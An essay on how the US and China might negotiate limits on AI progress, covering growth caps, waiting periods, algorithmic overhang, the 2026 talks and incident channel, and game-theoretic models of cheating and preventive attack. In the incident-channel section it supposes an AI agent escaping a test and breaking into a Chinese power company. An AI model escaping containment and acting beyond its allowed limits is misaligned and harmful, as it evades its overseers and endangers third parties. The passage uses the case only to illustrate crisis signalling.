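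A waiting period might help more as advance warning. If each government had to tell the other about a new model when the waiting period began, they would have 60 days to adjust their terms before the model started to speed up research. That is longer than the 30 days an emergency change lasts under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Anthropic's 14 days would leave very little time to negotiate. The current proposals don't provide this warning, because companies would notify an auditor in their own country, and a model's fingerprint doesn't show what the model can do. Amodei's rule also restricts only AI research, so a government could still use the model for cyberattacks during the wait.

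### Who stays ahead under a limit

Two limits that slow the frontier equally can have opposite effects on the gap between rivals. Suppose the leader scores 174 on Epoch's index, the record in early November 2026, and the follower is seven months behind. At the recent pace of 15.5 points a year, that puts the follower at about 165. They could agree that neither will improve by more than six points a year, or that neither will go above 180.

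| Time since the agreement | Growth limit: leader, follower | Gap | Ceiling at 180: leader, follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 174, 165 | 9 | 174, 165 | 9 |
| 6 months | 177, 168 | 9 | 180, 173 | 7 |
| 12 months | 180, 171 | 9 | 180, 180 | 0 |
| 24 months | 186, 177 | 9 | 180, 180 | 0 |

The growth limit preserves the lead, while the ceiling eliminates it within a year. The leader would prefer the growth limit and the follower would prefer the ceiling, so a negotiation about speed would quickly become a negotiation about who is ahead.

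A less obvious drawback of freezing the gap is that the follower is exposed for longer when the leader gains a dangerous ability. At the old pace, the follower reaches any given level seven months after the leader. When both grow by six points a year, the same nine points take 18 months to cover. If some dangerous ability, such as breaking the codes that protect military networks, appears at 180 on the index, the growth limit more than doubles the time during which only the leader has it. A growth limit would need separate terms for abilities like that, perhaps a ban on using them until both sides could defend themselves.

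Actual policies don't fit either column exactly. An equal cap on the share of compute used for research would keep the American advantage in chips. If the United States has nine times as much compute as China, a 15 per cent cap on both would still leave it with nine times as much for research. An equal cap on the amount of compute used for research would remove that advantage.

An equal waiting period falls between the two, because it causes a greater slowdown for the side whose research depends more on AI. In the simplified calculation, a leader whose capability doubles every month improves four times as fast as a follower whose capability doubles every four months. With a two-month wait for both, the leader improves only about 2.6 times as fast.

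A wait that applied only inside the leading company could even help the follower overtake it. The AI Futures Project expects that, under a long internal wait, companies would sell their models to the public before using them for their own research. It counts this as an advantage because society would have more time to respond. But a Chinese laboratory outside the agreement could then use an American company's newest model for AI research before the company was allowed to. Preventing that would require the wait to cover customers as well.

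### China and second place

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Avi Parrack (2026) argues that the United States could slow down even if China did not. He thinks the American advantage in compute, which he puts at about nine to one, matters more than a research lead of a few months. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, enough to do research roughly 1.9 times as fast. It could therefore match the Chinese laboratory's speed with less than a third of its chips and use the rest for safety, security and customers. Parrack adds that pacing might cause little delay overall, because accidents also slow laboratories down. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release.

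Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, likewise thinks that people who expect China to win if America slows down misjudge what China can do. An American slowdown would also slow any progress China makes by copying American work.

If Parrack is right, though, an agreement holding the United States and China to the same pace of AI progress would keep China behind for as long as it lasted. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will never agree to a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They propose that the United States prepare to "throttle" China's AI progress and use that threat to obtain a mutual deal.

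In terms of the bargaining models, throttling worsens China's outside option. Suppose Beijing expects 0.4 of AI's benefits from an open race. It would then refuse a deal that preserves the present gap and gives it 0.35. If Washington could reduce the share China expects from an open race to 0.3, perhaps by cutting off more chips, the same deal would become attractive.

The threat would work only if China believed the pressure would stop once it signed. Washington already restricts chip sales, and Amodei wants to keep export controls while seeking China's cooperation. If China expected to be slowed either way, it would gain nothing by agreeing. It might even conclude that its position was about to get worse and act while it still could, as the declining side does in Powell's model.

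Japan's experience with the naval treaties suggests that a country may accept second place and then change its mind. In the Washington treaty of 1922, Japan agreed to a battleship fleet three-fifths the size of the American or British one. When the prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, accepted further limits in 1930, the army and many right-wing politicians regarded it as treason, and he was shot that November. Japan grew less willing to accept an inferior position, and in 1934 it gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. The limits had lasted more than a decade, which would be a long time in AI.

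A gap that closed on a schedule might be easier for China to accept. If the leader in the table limited itself to four points a year and let the follower gain seven, the gap would shrink by a quarter of a point a month and close in three years. Each step would be small, and both sides would know the whole path beforehand. The United States would be giving up a lead that it might otherwise keep, so it would want a lot in return, and it might be tempted to stop following the schedule in the later years.

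*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. Even if this is right, both countries could prefer every option in the table to an open race and still fail to agree on one.

### Keeping the limit in place

Chadefaux's proof uses a game that ends after two periods, so the rising side never gets a chance to rebuild the strength it gave up. In a real agreement, the rising side might accept a limit one year and abandon it the next. The limit would then need its own means of enforcement, and the two sides would face the commitment problem over the speed of progress instead of the division of benefits.

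The seriousness of this problem depends on how quickly a side can reverse its restraint. The United States could not have rebuilt its scrapped battleships in a month. A company that has moved its chips from research to customers can move them back almost immediately, much as the two nuclear powers can return stored warheads to their missiles. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty partly addresses this by requiring countries that leave to surrender or disable their large clusters. This requirement makes restraint harder to reverse, though it also makes countries less willing to agree to the treaty.

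Reversible limits can still work if each side detects violations quickly. Parrack's figures imply that research speed rises with roughly the square root of compute, so a laboratory that cut research from 64 to 15 per cent of its compute would advance about half as fast, or about 7.5 points a year on Epoch's index instead of 15.5. A side that broke the cap unnoticed for a year would gain eight points on a side that kept it, which is nearly the whole American lead in the example. If fortnightly reports exposed the breach and the other side took four more weeks to respond, the violator would gain less than one point.

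By the same rule, a laboratory gains little from slight cheating. If it used 21 per cent of its compute for research under a 15 per cent cap, it would advance about 18 per cent faster than the cap allows. An agreement could probably survive that. The greater danger is a secret data centre, which auditors who only check the company's records would miss.

A cap on the share of compute used for research also loosens as companies buy more chips. If total compute doubles every year, a laboratory that cuts its research share from 64 to 15 per cent will regain its original amount of research compute in about two years. Negotiators would have to lower the share regularly or cap the amount instead.

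Chadefaux lists knowledge, training and experience as sources of strength that cannot be handed over, but argues that they matter mainly in combination with material things such as weapons. This is partly true of AI, since a better algorithm is of little use without chips to run it on. But a country would need fewer chips each year to use what it had learned. Chadefaux also accepts that his solution may fail when a capability comes in one piece, such as a country's first nuclear weapon. The ability to break codes poses the same problem, because a rising side cannot give up half of it to reassure a rival in the way it could scrap some of its ships.

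When something is both valuable in itself and a source of power, as computer chips are, Chadefaux finds that bargaining can also fail if the rising side cares less about the future than the declining side does. An impatient rising side won't give up much today in return for benefits later. He suggests that a rising democracy facing a declining autocracy might be the most dangerous pair, because autocrats can often plan further ahead. The United States and China would fit that description if the American lead were growing, but Chadefaux warns against judging a government's patience by its type of regime.

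### When a pause ends

Pauses can make step-by-step renegotiation harder by turning many small shifts into a large one. annawang warns that delaying training leads to an "algorithmic overhang", a stock of better methods that researchers develop during the delay and can apply all at once when training resumes. Lifland's estimate for Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a short halt in training may prevent little progress.

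Suppose two countries stop training frontier models for a year, while researchers in each make algorithms three times as efficient and each country's stock of chips doubles. Each country's first training run after the pause could be equivalent to one with six times as much compute. Because both made the same gains, their relative power would hardly change. But if one country had made its algorithms six times as efficient, its first run would have twice the effective compute of its rival's. Neither government could have predicted this advantage from test results, because there were no new models to test.

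The two sides could reduce the jump by lifting the limit in stages. If they let the effective size of training runs grow by half every three months, it would take about a year and a quarter to use up a sixfold overhang, and they could compare results after each stage. Capping the compute for experiments during the pause would also slow the build-up of the overhang. A waiting period like annawang's avoids much of the problem because companies can keep training while they wait.

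### Delayed benefits and third parties

Slower progress would also delay the benefits of AI. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is right about the pace, many people would die because of a two-month delay to such cures, and far more would die because of a delay of years. A cap on research would partly offset the loss by leaving more chips for today's models, so customers would get more service now but wait longer for better models. Whether slowing down is worthwhile depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is at full speed, and informed people disagree enormously about that.

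Other countries might catch up as well. Chadefaux shows that a state may refuse to weaken itself for the sake of one rival because another would take advantage. The more neighbours it has, the more it stands to lose from each concession. If the United States and China limited themselves to six points a year, a third country that was a year behind and kept advancing at 15.5 points a year would catch up in about 20 months.

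That calculation probably exaggerates the threat for now. Epoch's researchers estimate that the United States and China together have about four-fifths of the AI computing power installed since 2022. The rest of the world also relies on the leaders' models and chips. If the two countries agreed on limits, they could require others to accept the same limits in return for access to those models and chips. Their leverage would shrink as better algorithms reduced the number of chips a newcomer needed, so they would do better to include other countries from the start than to wait until one was close to catching up.

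## The US–China talks of 2026 and crisis studies of AI rivalry

In 2026 the United States and China held their first official talks about AI in two years. By December they had agreed to continue talking and to warn each other about serious AI incidents. According to the US government, they had also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. None of this limits what either country may build.

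### From Beijing to Shenzhen

An earlier attempt at AI talks had failed. Officials from both countries met in Geneva in May 2024, but Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts while China's team included political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog*.

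Trump and Xi agreed to restart AI talks when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The consultant Paul Triolo told Reuters that the first meeting was unlikely to solve any major problems, though officials might agree on basic terms, such as the definition of a frontier model (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). China's commerce ministry said the meeting took place in September as part of a round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

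At their Washington summit later that month, the two leaders agreed that the dialogue would meet again by November and that their governments would set up a channel for AI incidents. China's foreign ministry confirmed both plans in a one-page statement. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it wasn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

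On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the November round had not yet taken place a week later, and neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. It is unclear whether officials held that round or what it produced.

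The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed it would be good to have "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what those were.

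The next day, Bessent was more specific, saying both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

### What the agreements require

None of these commitments is a treaty, and either government could drop them without a formal withdrawal.

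| Commitment | What the other side can check |
|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on AI | Whether officials turn up |
| Channel for AI incidents | Whether a warning arrives, but not whether the sender held one back |
| Exchange of testing methods (expected) | Whether the methods work, but not whether the sender has better ones |
| Human involvement in major military operations | Very little |

The November meeting was the only AI commitment with a reported date. The reported terms include no schedule for reviewing the others.

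The military commitment is also vague. In a single sentence, Bessent said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The first phrase would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might not. It is also unclear whether a large cyberattack by AI agents counts as a major military action. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. An officer who approved a thousand AI recommendations an hour would be involved in every decision but have less than four seconds for each, and a foreign observer could not distinguish this from careful review.

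Still, the statement goes further than the one made in Lima two years earlier, which covered only nuclear weapons. A different American president agreed to it, so step-by-step progress is possible even after a change of government. But AI moved much faster, with the top score on Epoch's index rising from 142 to 174 between December 2024 and November 2026.

The incident channel could be more useful than it looks. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes a test and breaks into a Chinese power company. Beijing might think an accident and an attack equally likely. Washington's claim that it was an accident would prove nothing, since an attacker could say the same. Instructions for shutting the agent down would be more convincing, because sending them would spoil a real attack. If Washington would send such instructions in 90 per cent of accidents but only 10 per cent of attacks, receiving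 them should lower Beijing's estimate of the chance of an attack from 50 to 10 per cent.

By the same arithmetic, silence would raise that estimate to 90 per cent. But a government may be silent because it doesn't know about the incident. A company may need days to discover what its agents have done, or may prefer not to tell anyone. The channel could make an innocent delay look hostile unless companies have to report incidents to their own governments quickly.

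### Whether this is serial renegotiation

Bessent came close to describing step-by-step renegotiation in his November speech, when he said that as AI advances, "so will the need to engage in new areas of risk management". The commitments so far resemble the opening stages of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

The US and China have little to renegotiate yet. An incident channel is useful to both countries whoever is ahead, so a ten-point shift in relative power would give neither a reason to abandon it. The channel may well last for years, but that would be almost no evidence about whether a cap on compute could survive the same shift.

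The same two governments are much closer to serial renegotiation on trade. In September they extended their tariff truce by only two months, and Trump and Xi will probably decide its fate at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They have also discussed reducing tariffs on about $30 billion of each other's goods. These are specific terms with an early end date, the best choice under Koremenos's model when governments are unsure who will gain. But tariffs are an easy case because importers know what they are paying, either side can reverse a cut quickly, and cheaper goods such as holiday decorations give neither side a military advantage.

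Miami will be the leaders' fourth meeting of 2026, after gaps of about four months, eight weeks and four weeks. If relative power moved by one point a month, as in the earlier illustration, it would shift by about four, two and one points between these meetings. The recent pace would be just about enough to keep each shift within the two-point threshold for an agreement whose collapse would destroy 2 per cent of the total. No treaty procedure described earlier regularly brings two rivals together so often.

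However, that pace depends heavily on the two presidents. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management looked like an attempt to make the stability "more durable and institutionalized". The Geneva talks are a reason to doubt that this stability will outlast the present leaders. An AI agreement that relied on monthly amendments would be at risk if one president stopped attending.

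### The case for starting small

Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, argues that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. This is possible because small steps do not require the two governments to agree on which of them is stronger. Small steps can also prepare for larger ones, because officials cannot limit frontier models until they agree on what one is, or limit capabilities without tests that both sides accept.

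Regular contact may help in a crisis even if the meetings produce no new terms. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want Washington and Beijing to develop a habit of talking before they need it. An official can judge an alarming message more easily if she has met the person who sent it.

The objection is that AI will advance too quickly for slow talks. Six months after the leaders agreed to start a dialogue, the public still did not know who would answer a call on the incident channel. At the past year's pace, the best score on Epoch's index rises by about ten points in six months, roughly the American lead over China. If the two sides spend another two years on definitions and testing methods, the balance may change before they begin serious bargaining.

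This objection seems right about limits on AI development, but it is not a reason to give up the smaller measures. The incident channel would be worth having even if no larger agreement followed. It would be a mistake, though, to count it as progress on restraint, because neither government has given anything up yet.

### Export controls and a stronger rival

Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. These restrictions could affect the two countries' relative power far more than anything their leaders agreed about AI. Bessent also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said were being used in cyberattacks.

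Washington is therefore trying to preserve the imbalance between the two countries while discussing safety separately. Brookings lists Chinese access to American models and the dialogue's relationship to chip controls among the unsettled questions.

Goldstein and Salib's proposal to "throttle" Chinese AI works only if China expects the pressure to ease once it signs a deal. New restrictions just before a summit give Beijing reason to doubt that talking will bring relief, though Washington might reply that China hadn't offered anything in return.

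China can also make itself harder to pressure by producing its own chips. The most advanced chip it can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, and Bessent says it has ordered few of them while it tries to build its own supply. Suppose American restrictions could push China's share of AI's benefits down to 0.30 today, but only to 0.38 once it makes good chips itself. China would then find a deal offering 0.33 attractive today but unacceptable once it had those chips. If Beijing expects to have them soon, it has good reason to put off a serious agreement.

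Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips, so he may see little need to offer much now. Both governments could then prefer to wait, each expecting better terms later, and at least one of them would be wrong. This would be the familiar problem of mutual optimism, except that it would lead to delay instead of war.

China also has leverage. It restricted exports of rare earths, the minerals used in magnets and electronics, in response to American tariffs in 2025, and the two sides were still discussing supplies in September. Because the AI dialogue began inside the trade talks, officials could in principle exchange easier access to chips for a more reliable supply of minerals. Such a deal would make the talks much more relevant to the balance of power, but it would also let a tariff dispute interrupt work on AI safety.

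### When one round of cheating decides everything

Analysts often compare an AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by breaking an agreement whatever the other does, but both do better if they keep it than if they both break it. Suppose the United States and China each get 3 a year if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If they play only once, both race.

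They can do better if they play every year and each threatens to race permanently once the other does. With a discount factor of 0.9, holding back is worth 30 to each side. Cheating is worth 4 in the first year and 2 in every later year, for a discounted total of 22, so neither cheats.

Now suppose that a year of racing alone has some chance of producing a permanent lead worth 4 a year. Cheating becomes the better choice once that chance exceeds about 44 per cent. A government that thought it had an even chance of a decisive breakthrough would therefore cheat, even if the breakthrough never came. Gradual progress helps by making a one-year head start less likely to be decisive.

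The payoffs change if both governments believe that racing could make them lose control of AI. If racing while the other side holds back is worth only 2.5, each side prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. Each then mainly needs reassurance that the other will hold back. Evidence of danger could change what each government wants, which may be the best long-term argument for sharing test results and reporting incidents. Trump's comments in Shenzhen suggest that he still sees regulation largely as an obstacle.

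### The risk of preventive attack

In their RAND study, Burdette and Demelash consider a preventive attack unlikely, but they think a country would be more likely to launch one to keep a monopoly on artificial general intelligence than to stop a rival from getting it.

Powell's threshold suggests why a monopoly might be dangerous. For very patient rivals, the threshold is 25 percentage points if war would destroy a fifth of the benefits. A country whose monopoly gave it an 80 per cent chance of winning would lose 30 points, more than the threshold, if its rival caught up in one step and made the contest even. If its lead had only ever given it a 60 per cent chance, it would lose ten. Steady progress with a close follower therefore reduces the temptation to attack, because the leader has less to lose at once. Secrecy could undo this benefit if the leader wrongly believed that it had no close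 follower.

No country has had such a monopoly, so these judgements rest on argument. The answer depends heavily on the scenario's assumptions about how much power AI would confer and how long an attack would delay a rival. For example, an attack that set China back by three months would be much less appealing than one that ended its programme.

Role-playing exercises can show how people react when they are tired or misread a message, which formal models leave out. But players are not national leaders, and nobody dies when they order an attack. The organisers also decide in advance how capable the AI is and what each team knows, which may largely determine the outcome. These exercises are better at revealing options that planners have overlooked than at estimating how often a real crisis would end in war.

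### Promising restraint before the lead is clear

Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* finds that the United States could reassure its rivals much more easily while they are still unsure that it will gain a decisive advantage. Waiting until they are more certain would therefore require larger concessions. Suppose Beijing sees a 20 per cent chance that the United States will gain such an advantage and use it to impose terms that deprive China of 0.3 of the benefits. The expected loss is 0.06, and a modest concession, such as access to some American models, might offset it. If a breakthrough raised the chance to 80 per cent, the expected loss would be 0.24, and Washington would have to concede far more to provide the same reassurance.

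The two governments have used some of this uncertain period to build contacts through the 2026 talks, but they have offered each other little reassurance of this kind. A promise to warn China about an escaped AI agent does not cover what the United States would do with a decisive lead. The talks also have not been tested by a sudden, one-sided advance. If one government discovered that its rival's AI could disable its networks, its officials would have to decide whether to use the new channel or keep the discovery secret while they looked for a defence.
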